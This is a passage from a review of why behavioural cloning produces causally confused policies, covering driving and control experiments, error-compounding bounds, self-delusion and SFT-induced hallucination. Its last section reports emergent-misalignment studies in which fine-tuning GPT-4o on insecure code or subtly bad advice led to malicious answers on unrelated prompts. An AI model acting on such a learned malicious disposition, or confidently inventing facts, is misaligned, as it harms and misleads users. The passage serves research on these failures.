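As evidence from a more realistic task, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). That study trained a policy to imitate the navigation system built into the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of its driving. The policy saw the view through the windscreen and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed where the car had just been.

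Wang and colleagues tested each policy at eight locations it had not seen in training, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car stopped or got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over briefly, which counted as an intervention. De Haan and colleagues quote the first two rows of this table. The last two rows come from a version in which the plan always had north at the top.

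| Overhead plan | Car's history | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

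Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the cloning objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better. With the history, the policy scored 0.834, which means it gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43 per cent. Without the history, it scored 0.989, which corresponds to 37 per cent. The policy with the history therefore predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far between interventions and hit things about twice as often.

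The collision figures vary widely between runs, but the effect is in the same direction for both versions of the plan. Comparisons within a column are more reliable than the absolute values, because the two columns seem inconsistent. A rate of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would mean one about every 77 metres, far less than the distance in the same row if that is also in metres. The columns may average the runs differently.

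Wang and colleagues blame behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data. This can't be overfitting in the usual sense, because the history also improved predictions on recordings the network had never seen. De Haan and colleagues' explanation, that the policy used the history to infer its past actions, fits the pattern better, but it remains an inference because neither group tested which part of the input the policy relied on. Extra information can also make driving worse without improving prediction. When Wang and colleagues added a road map to the plan that turns with the car, the distance between interventions fell to 218.94 and prediction got slightly worse, at 1.010.

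### Cars that stop and do not restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) report the clearest natural case in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They cloned a scripted expert in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right". In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always stationary a moment later, so low speed predicts no acceleration, and the cloned car has trouble setting off again after it stops. Researchers call this the inertia problem.

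Hiding the speedometer isn't a satisfactory solution because a driver should respond to speed, unlike the brake light. Codevilla and colleagues included speed because the policy can't otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) finds that such problems are worst in models that receive the car's speed or their own previous commands as input. It adds that each extra variable spreads the same recordings over more combinations, so the car is more likely to meet a combination that the recordings barely cover. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' argument that poor coverage is often the underlying problem.

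Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of episodes failed because the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Policies trained on ten hours performed best overall in most of the test conditions, particularly in dense traffic and unfamiliar surroundings. They argue that extra hours mostly add ordinary driving, so examples of common patterns accumulate faster than the rare examples that would correct them.

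Their remedy was to train the visual part of the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well, so that the policy would use visible signs, such as a clear road or a green light, and depend less on the speedometer. In a new town with new weather, the share of episodes completed without a crash rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose from 54 to 56 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Some cars still failed to restart. A remedy that simply makes the car more likely to move is also risky, because speeding up in the wrong situation can cause a collision, as Bahari (2021) points out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*.

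Chance also affected what policies learned from the same recordings. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One tended to run into other vehicles. The other crashed less but often stopped when there was no danger, and ran out of time.

Despite these faults, cloning did well against the alternatives of the time. On an older, easier CARLA test in a new town with traffic, Codevilla and colleagues' policy completed 90 per cent of episodes, while CIRL, a method that added RL to imitation, completed 62 per cent. The training method may not explain the whole gap, because the networks also differed and Codevilla and colleagues reported the best of five training runs. Still, the result makes it hard to argue from driving tests that imitation was simply the worse approach.

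### Policies that repeat themselves

In these driving experiments, the researchers inferred from poor driving that the policy was following its past behaviour. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked for direct evidence in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They used six simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and Hopper, and let the policy see the positions of the joints but not their speeds. Two consecutive observations reveal the speeds, but they also make it easy to work out the previous action.

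If a policy mostly repeats its earlier actions, its next action should be easy to predict from them. Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine, first for the expert and then for the clone. The clone was more predictable in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was $1.07\times10^{-3}$ for the clone and $8.60\times10^{-3}$ for the expert. Across the tasks, the larger the gap in predictability, the smaller the share of the expert's reward the clone tended to earn.

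This test is suggestive but doesn't establish what caused what. Some of the half-cheetahs never started to move, and a body that stays still is easy to predict, whatever the reason for its stillness. The remedy is better evidence because it acts directly on the suspected cause.

Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which turns the two observations into a set of internal features $e_t$, and a second part that chooses the action $a_t$ from them. They then trained an adversary, a third network that tries to guess the previous action. The encoder learned to defeat the adversary while still supporting good predictions of the expert's next action. Removing everything about the previous action would have thrown away useful information, since the two actions are often similar for good reasons. The adversary therefore also received the expert's current action, which gave the encoder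 an incentive to increase

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t,\,a_t),$$

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the features and the current action are known. Only information about the previous action that the current one doesn't share counts against the encoder. The full method also limited how much information of any kind could pass through the features.

The table gives the average total reward per episode. For Reacher, where all the rewards are negative, a value closer to zero is better.

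| Task | Clone, one observation | Clone, two observations | Two observations with the remedy | RL expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second observation improved performance in five of the six tasks, even though the clone was copying its own earlier actions, because the observation revealed speeds, which helped more than the copying hurt. These results show that a policy can be causally confused without performing worse when given more information, which De Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom.

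The remedy raised the reward in every task and made the policies less repetitive. The Hopper result was the reverse of the Pong result. Using the adversary alone, without the general limit on information, increased the error in predicting the expert's next action from $0.89\times10^{-3}$ to $9.48\times10^{-3}$, but raised the reward from 293 to 683.

In Humanoid, every cloned policy fell far short of the expert, so copying can explain only a small part of the gap. Wen and colleagues report that their improvement on tasks with image inputs was not yet significant.

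### Remedies that supply a hint

Wen and colleagues knew in advance that the previous action was the culprit. Other researchers have tried to manage with less specific knowledge.

The Pong scoreboard study proposes OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during cloning. OREO first trains a network to describe each patch of an image with one of 512 codes. Patches with similar contents, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to share a code. For each training image, OREO drops each code with probability 0.5 and blanks the matching parts of the policy's internal representation of the image. The planted number disappears from about half the training images, so the policy has to learn to act without it.

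*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* compared plain behavioural cloning with its own method, OREO, on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, plain cloning averaged 73.2 and OREO 105.6. The median rose less, from 44.1 to 51.2, so large gains in some games account for much of the rise in the average. OREO scored lower than plain cloning in a few games, including Asterix and Breakout. In the driving simulator CARLA, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised the success rate from 43 to 70 per cent on routes with one turn and from 18 to 30 per cent on routes with moving obstacles.

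OREO does not identify which objects are causes. Hiding random square blocks, without using any information about objects, raised the Atari average to 91.7, a gain more than half as large as OREO's. OREO also outperformed the other methods on games without the planted number. Some of its benefit may therefore come from a general improvement in what the network learns, so these results are weaker evidence about the cause than Wen and colleagues' results with an adversary.

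*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the first step of each demonstration. Later in a run, nearly all variables are correlated because they share a history. The first step has no history, so spurious correlations there come mainly from how the scene was set up. If the experimenter chooses the starting state at random, this removes those correlations too.

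The method then keeps a feature of the first observation if some part of the starting state, such as the angle of a pole, is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's first few actions. It hides the rest. For example, it would hide a brake light whose first setting was unrelated to the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never hides a feature the expert uses. It may keep some that the expert ignores.

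Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on images of a pole balanced on a cart and of a two-jointed arm reaching for a target. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of the image showed the previous action. The method did substantially better than plain cloning and approached the result of covering the corner by hand, although a gap remained for the arm. It didn't require querying the expert or using a reward, but the experimenter had to control how each demonstration began, which is easy in a simulator and much harder on a public road. The method also depends on separating irrelevant features from useful ones, and the researchers suspect that imperfect separation caused the gap.

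A human demonstrator can also supply the hint, because people tend to look at what matters to their decision. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the eye movements of people playing Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in CARLA for 71 minutes. They turned the gaze points into a map of where the person was attending, including points from shortly before and after each frame. Training then minimised

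$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GP}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary cloning loss, the second is the mismatch between the person's gaze map and the parts of the image that most activate the network, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The policy doesn't need gaze data once training is over.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that their method improved on plain cloning by 179 per cent more than the next-best method did in Atari, and by 76 per cent more in CARLA. These percentages compare improvements rather than scores, so if the next-best method added 10 points to cloning's Atari score, theirs would have added about 28.

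The researchers' argument for using gaze assumes that changes in irrelevant features don't affect where the expert looks, though they concede that people do get distracted. Gaze also can't distinguish between two features in the same place. In the robot-arm method CIVIL, teachers give a more deliberate hint than gaze by marking and describing the relevant objects.

### More data and larger policies

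More data did not reliably remove the problem in these experiments. Extra demonstrations eventually overcame the effect of the planted action in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, but not in others. In Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments, training on more hours of driving increased the number of cars that stayed still. OREO improved on plain cloning across sets of 5 to 50 demonstrations, which suggests that the larger sets had not solved the problem either.

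This is consistent with Marty and colleagues' account, in which more data favours the robust rule only if that rule fits the recordings better than the shortcut does. The content of the new recordings therefore matters more than their number.

Larger networks and pretraining have helped in other ways. On empty roads in the new town, Codevilla and colleagues' deeper network completed 66 per cent of episodes even without speed prediction, against 24 per cent for an earlier, smaller network. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may explain part of this gain. By their measure, it reduced the variation between random seeds from 23 to 4 per cent on empty roads, but only from 42 to 38 per cent in dense traffic. The larger network still had the inertia problem.

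These networks are far smaller than current robot policies that map images and written instructions to actions, and each learned from one game or simulator. The results therefore can't show how often the larger policies take shortcuts. Pretraining on varied images and text could make the right features easier to use. Pooling demonstrations from many laboratories also adds variety, but that variety doesn't necessarily help. If one laboratory recorded only drawers, always on a white table, and another recorded only cups, always on a wooden one, the combined dataset would be larger and more diverse than either, but the colour of the table would predict the task perfectly. A policy could then ignore the instruction and open the drawer whenever the table was white. Recording both tasks on both tables would break that link without more demonstrations.

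### What the remedies reveal about the cause

The strongest causal evidence comes from planting the previous action in the policy's input. De Haan and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the architecture the same and changed only what the policy could see, so the extra information must have caused the difference in reward. Wen and colleagues found support for the same conclusion by using an adversary to remove information about the previous action. After this training on Hopper, another network could recover the previous action no better from the policy's internal features and the current action than from the current action alone, and the policy's reward had risen.

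The successful remedies also add something that ordinary recordings lack, such as a reward, an expert's answer, a randomised start or a person's gaze. This fits de Haan and colleagues' argument that recordings alone generally don't show which features the expert used. OREO is a partial exception because it adds only the assumption that a policy shouldn't depend on any single object.

One further result suggests that the problem comes from learning from fixed recordings rather than from imitation itself. De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which still trains the policy to imitate the expert, but lets it act during training and rewards it when a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL avoided the confusion in Hopper, where adding the previous action made no significant difference to its reward. However, it needed about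 1,500 episodes of practice, compared with tens for the search over causal graphs, and it did no better than chance in the Atari games.

### Goal failure or capability failure?

Nearly all the policies described here failed in capability, as did the car that never moves off from the traffic lights. One of Wen and colleagues' walkers falls because its right knee repeats the same movement and never bends, and the half-cheetah stays where it is. In Langosco and colleagues' terms, a fixed rule such as "repeat the last action" explains this behaviour at least as well as any reward the policy might be pursuing.

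The simpler explanation for the car that stops needlessly is that low speed makes its policy predict no acceleration. This case is slightly harder because an observer could also describe the car as pursuing the goal of standing still. But an agent with that goal would brake whenever it could, while the cloned car drives normally until something brings it to a halt, so attributing the goal to it adds nothing to the explanation.

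A policy with a low Atari score could in principle be playing skilfully towards some other end, and average rewards would not show this. The researchers were looking for poor performance and had little reason to check for a wrong goal. None of these imitation experiments ran an equivalent of the CoinRun test, in which they would clone an expert whose demonstrations fitted two distinct goals and then observe which one the policy pursued. The experiments show that cloning can produce a policy that predicts the expert's actions well and still acts badly, but they provide no rate of goal failure to compare with RL's.

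## What changes once the imitator acts on its own?

A cloned policy learns from situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, but once it runs, its own actions determine the situations it faces. This can cause errors even if the policy relies on no spurious feature. One mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where the policy makes more mistakes. And if the demonstrator knew something the policy can't observe, the policy may guess an action and then continue as if the demonstrator had chosen it.

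### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and a policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of $T$.

Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it is in situations the expert would also have reached. Its chance of having disagreed by step $t$ is therefore at most the sum of its error rates up to that step. After a disagreement, the recordings guarantee nothing about its behaviour, so the proof assumes that every remaining step costs the full 1. If $\epsilon_i$ is the error rate at step $i$, then

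$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t)\;\le\;T(\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_T)=T^2\epsilon.$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the bound is 100 errors, the most possible in 100 steps. A policy can reach this bound if it always gets the first step wrong, can never recover, and matches the expert everywhere else the expert goes. On held-out recordings it makes one error in 100 steps, but when it acts alone it gets all 100 wrong. If it instead had a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, again with no recovery, it would get about 37 steps wrong on average.

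Partial recovery doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. By the paper's formula, a model that errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item makes about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it has to use its own output instead.

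The same paper introduces DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which de Haan and colleagues compared with their own method. DAgger starts with the expert's demonstrations. Each round adds the expert's labels for the situations the latest policy reached, then trains a new policy on all the data so far. The developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. A careful driver's recordings may never show how to get back from the verge, but DAgger collects the expert's labels for that situation once the policy drifts there.

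To see why this helps, suppose the final policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine runs in which the policy acts first and the expert finishes. Giving the policy one more step adds at most $u$, and only if the two disagree at that step, so the average increase is at most $u\epsilon$. Extending the policy's turn to all $T$ steps gives

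$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;uT\epsilon.$$

With $u=1$, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant to this bound, and the number of training rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

The improvement depends on the policy being able to recover from a mistake. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 100 again. The comparison also assumes the same $\epsilon$ for both methods, but DAgger's policy has to fit the expert in a wider range of situations, so its error rate may be higher.

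### When the quadratic growth disappears

Spencer and colleagues attribute causal confusion to poor coverage or a network that can't fit the expert, and they use these two factors to describe three regimes of difficulty. In the table, $C$ is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's rule? | Does the expert reach every situation the policy reaches? | Limit on cloning's extra cost |
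|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | approaches 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, even if rarely | the smaller of $CuT\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Hard | no | no | $T^2\epsilon$ |

If $C$ were 5 and $u$ were 1 in the running example, the limit in the Goldilocks regime would be 5. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real applications fall into this regime. One of their algorithms runs the policy in a simulator and gives more weight to the demonstrated situations that the policy reaches more often than the expert did. If the weights are accurate, this brings the limit back to $uT\epsilon$ without querying the expert further. They argue that the hard regime requires further access to the expert.

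Experiments by Spencer and colleagues suggest the usual test tasks are easy. With 25 demonstrations per task, cloned policies matched the expert's perfect score in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The cloned policies averaged 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 in Hopper, and 4,605 against 4,487 in HalfCheetah. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues, among others, had found that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This makes it less likely that every poor score in those experiments reflects a basic limit of cloning. These results don't contradict the much lower scores of Wen and colleagues' clones on some of the same simulated bodies, because those clones couldn't observe joint speeds.

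Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, put the easy regime on a firmer footing. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the expert's, and that cloning uses the log-probability objective. With $n$ demonstrations, the following then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

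Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

The proof compares whole runs by the policy and by the expert, which are identical until the first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. If this chance is $p$, the policy's average loss is at most $Rp$, because it loses at most $R$ in a run with a disagreement and nothing in the others.

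The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error per step as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. A longer demonstration gives more information about the same network. By Foster and colleagues' measure, a policy with a 1 per cent chance of error at each of 100 steps is badly trained, since it departs from the expert in 63 per cent of runs. A policy that departs in only 1 per cent of runs has an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0001, so even the quadratic bound is only 1.

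Quadratic growth can return when these assumptions fail. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, longer tasks require it to learn more rules, and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and in the worst case asking the expert doesn't reduce that number. If the network can't represent the expert, the remaining error per step can accumulate as before.

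Foster and colleagues cloned expert policies on tasks of 50 to 500 steps, using the same architecture for the clone and the expert. In Walker2D and the Atari game Beamrider, the clones did not lose more reward on longer tasks. A small language model that had to close a series of brackets in the right order did lose more reward as the sequences got longer, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex rule.

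The problem can be worse for robots that choose continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with $T$ for broad classes of cloning methods, however long the demonstrations are. This is a worst-case result, and errors did not grow exponentially in Walker2D, which also has continuous actions. In response to the worst case, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes two changes outside the learning procedure, which are collecting more varied demonstrations and having the policy commit to several actions at a time.

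### Learning from a better or noisier teacher

Language models allow a direct comparison between training on recorded examples and training on the model's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model computes how probable that answer would have been as its own output. The student learns from these probabilities, much as a learner in DAgger learns from an expert's corrections, without needing a reward.

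In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained small models with RL to serve as teachers, then trained fresh copies of the starting models to imitate them. On number puzzles and school and competition mathematics, students trained with SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher. On-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor training speed.

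SFT fell well short when the demonstrations came from a source the student couldn't represent, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Zhang and colleagues show that this can happen even in a single-step task, where errors can't accumulate. The larger model may give almost no probability to the answers the student could learn, so its demonstrations rarely contain them. But demonstrations from outside the student's model family also differ in style and content, so we can't attribute the whole gap to what the student can represent.

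Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from reports that on-policy distillation beats SFT even when the teacher and student share an architecture. They attribute this gap to noise. Their teacher follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and a corrupting one otherwise, and the student has to match the good policy. The chance that a 100-step recording contains no corrupted steps is 37 per cent if $\eta$ is 0.01, but only about 1 in 38,000 if $\eta$ is 0.1.

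They prove that, once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/T$, the number of recordings cloning needs can grow exponentially with $T$. If the same noisy teacher instead labels situations the student itself reaches, the number needed grows only as about $T^2$. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, this kind of training did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it was clean. The two papers' results are consistent if Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained teachers made few random errors.

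These results concern how well a policy does the intended task, and the failures they predict are mostly capability failures, since there is little reason to expect a policy to act skilfully in a situation unlike any demonstration. A policy that has learned several tasks could conceivably pursue a coherent wrong goal. For example, a robot reaching for a cup might drift so close to a drawer handle that the view resembles its drawer demonstrations, and then competently open the drawer. In the bounds, this would be lost reward, just like dropping the cup.

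### When a guess looks like evidence

Hidden information can lead more directly to a wrong goal. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator sees recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

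The expert opened the left box in half the recordings, so an imitator that copies these frequencies picks a box at random. Suppose it picks the left one. Before anyone opens the box, the probability that it holds the prize depends on how the imitator treats that choice:

$$P(\text{prize left}\mid\text{choose left})=\frac{1\times0.5}{1\times0.5+0\times0.5}=1,$$

$$P(\text{prize left}\mid do(\text{choose left}))=0.5.$$

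The first line treats the choice as the expert's, and the expert would have chosen left only if the prize were there. The second treats it as the imitator's own random pick, which is no evidence of where the prize is. A network trained to continue the recordings learns the first line, because in every recording the chosen box held the prize. It therefore predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

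In a longer task, the delusion can also affect later choices. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60 per cent of the time, and each other arm 10 per cent. The imitator doesn't know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

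Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as its own, the probability that arm 3 is best should fall to about 8 per cent. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 per cent, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, while a losing pull is only three times as likely on a bad arm. An imitator that treats its own pulls as the expert's therefore becomes more confident in arm 3 each time it loses, with the odds of arm 3 against any other arm doubling on each losing pull.

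Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for an imitator that treats its past actions as the expert's, and three for one that treats them as its own. The first settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a bad arm in the other two. The second favoured the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each are only an illustration, but the odds explain the pattern.

An imitator stuck on arm 3, like a copycat policy, needs no goal to explain its behaviour. The case for a goal failure is stronger when the hidden information is the expert's goal, which Ortega and colleagues' framework allows. For example, a robot that learned from recordings of people making tea and people making coffee might receive no instruction and happen to reach for the coffee. It would then treat that action as evidence that the task is coffee, and make it well for someone who wanted tea. Because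 the robot could have made tea, this is a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition. But this wrong goal may last for only one run, unlike the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right, and an explicit request for tea would prevent it.

The delusion is specific to learning from recordings, since an RL agent that trusted a bad arm would lose reward during training. Imitation can also avoid the problem if the expert is available during training. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the imitator acts, the expert shows what it would have done at that point, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. The imitator learns what usually follows both its own actions and the expert's.

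DAgger uses the same kind of answer, but for a different reason. Its advantage shrinks as the policy gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the delusion remains even with a perfect predictor and unlimited recordings. If the imitator departs from the recorded action, that recording can't show what the expert would have done next. Another recording that begins with the imitator's action may come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone in this setting as an open problem. The delusion has little effect when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

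*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the imitator starts without the expert's information but could work it out during the run. The paper proves that methods that let the imitator act during training, with or without an expert to question, are better equipped for such tasks. These methods learn to recover from poor early actions. An imitator trained only on recordings treats its own early actions as the expert's and often repeats them. Hidden information may therefore also cause the repetition seen in copycat policies.

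### When imitation is possible at all

Even without the delusion, an imitator wins the prize in the two-box game only half the time, while the expert always wins. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) study when an imitator can match an expert even though the two observe different things. They call the expert's performance imitable if, given the recordings and a causal graph of the task, some policy available to the imitator is certain to produce the same distribution of outcomes.

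Ordinary cloning is justified under their simplest condition, which is that the imitator observes every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden factor influences that action. Spencer and colleagues cite a related result from the same work, that imitation is always possible if the expert and the imitator can choose from the same set of policies.

An imitator doesn't always need to see what caused the expert's choices. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good routes based on which song is on the radio. An imitator that can't hear the radio can choose each route as often as the driver did and will arrive just as reliably. But in the two-box game, the hidden prize affects both the expert's choice and the outcome, so choosing each box as often as the expert did isn't enough to match the expert's results.

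Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim express the difference as a "π-backdoor criterion". It is met when the imitator can observe a set of features that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. A label showing which box held the prize would meet it. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) describes their graphical test as necessary and sufficient. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give a necessary and sufficient test for tasks with several decisions.

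These tests are hard to apply in practice because they require the causal graph, which recordings alone generally don't determine. They also measure outcomes rather than goals, so an imitator that fails may have the right goal but too little information to achieve it.

### Demonstrations with facts the model lacks

In SFT, the information hidden from the model can be something the human writer knows. Suppose a writer answers a question about an obscure composer's birthplace, and the language model has never learned the answer. The writer followed the rule "say what you know", but the example also fits the rule "name a town". If many examples are like this, training may teach the model to assert things it doesn't know.

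Cloning encourages a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model finds ten towns equally likely and every demonstration names one. It does best on a new question by giving each town a probability of 0.1, for a log-probability score of −2.3. Giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.2 would leave 0.08 for each town and lower the score to −2.5, since the demonstrations never contain that answer. A reward of 1 for a correct town, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know" would favour admitting ignorance, because guessing would average −0.8. If a wrong town also got 0, the reward would favour guessing, as cloning does.

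Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on questions a model had to answer from memory. They varied the share of SFT examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes evidence that fine-tuning on facts a model is already likely to get right leads to higher test accuracy and less overfitting than fine-tuning on everything.

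Later work suggests how the habit spreads. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one earlier study found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples did. If so, examples that answer such questions with "I don't know" should teach the model to do the same. Another study found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which suggests that the model overgeneralises particular facts as well as learning a general habit of asserting. The 2025 paper notes that most previous experiments mixed types of knowledge in training, and it separates them to see which ones cause the false answers.

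Self-delusion could make a false answer harder to correct. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers. Text written by people who had seen the menu would be good evidence of what was on it, and a model trained only to continue such text may treat its own guess as equally good evidence. This invented conversation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

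A false birthplace is a mistake, but the habit of inventing one is harder to classify, because the model could have admitted ignorance and instead behaves as though it were trying to sound informed. The training examples explain the habit without any such aim, since they gave a town at that point and the model does the same. The case for a wrong goal would be stronger if the model also did things that no example showed, such as steering the conversation away from questions that would expose the invention.

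## Do language models trained by imitation pick up wrong goals?

SFT can change a language model in ways that its examples never show. A model that learns to name a town when it doesn't know the answer has picked up a habit close to its examples. Since 2025, researchers have found much wider changes, in which models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of example gave malicious, sycophantic or antiquated answers to unrelated questions.

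The fine-tuning used no reward, so imitation alone was enough to cause these changes. However, most of the starting models were finished chatbots, which their developers had typically already trained with RL. The experiments therefore show the effect of further imitation training on such models, but not what training by imitation from start to finish would do.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues began this line of research in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a chatbot model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in January 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025)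 describes the original experiment and extends it.

At least three explanations fit those examples. The assistant might write insecure code because it is careless, because this kind of request calls for it, or because it wants to harm the user. All three would produce the same code, but only the third would also lead to malice elsewhere. The fine-tuned model sometimes behaved as though it had learned the third.

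A control experiment supports this reading. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in teaching. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that this educational context reduced the broad misalignment. Giving a flawed example to someone who wants one for a lesson harms nobody, so malice no longer explains the code well. The responses were the same in both cases, so the effect depended on what the request implied about the assistant's reasons.

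Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested models fine-tuned on this data with 44 prompts, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power.

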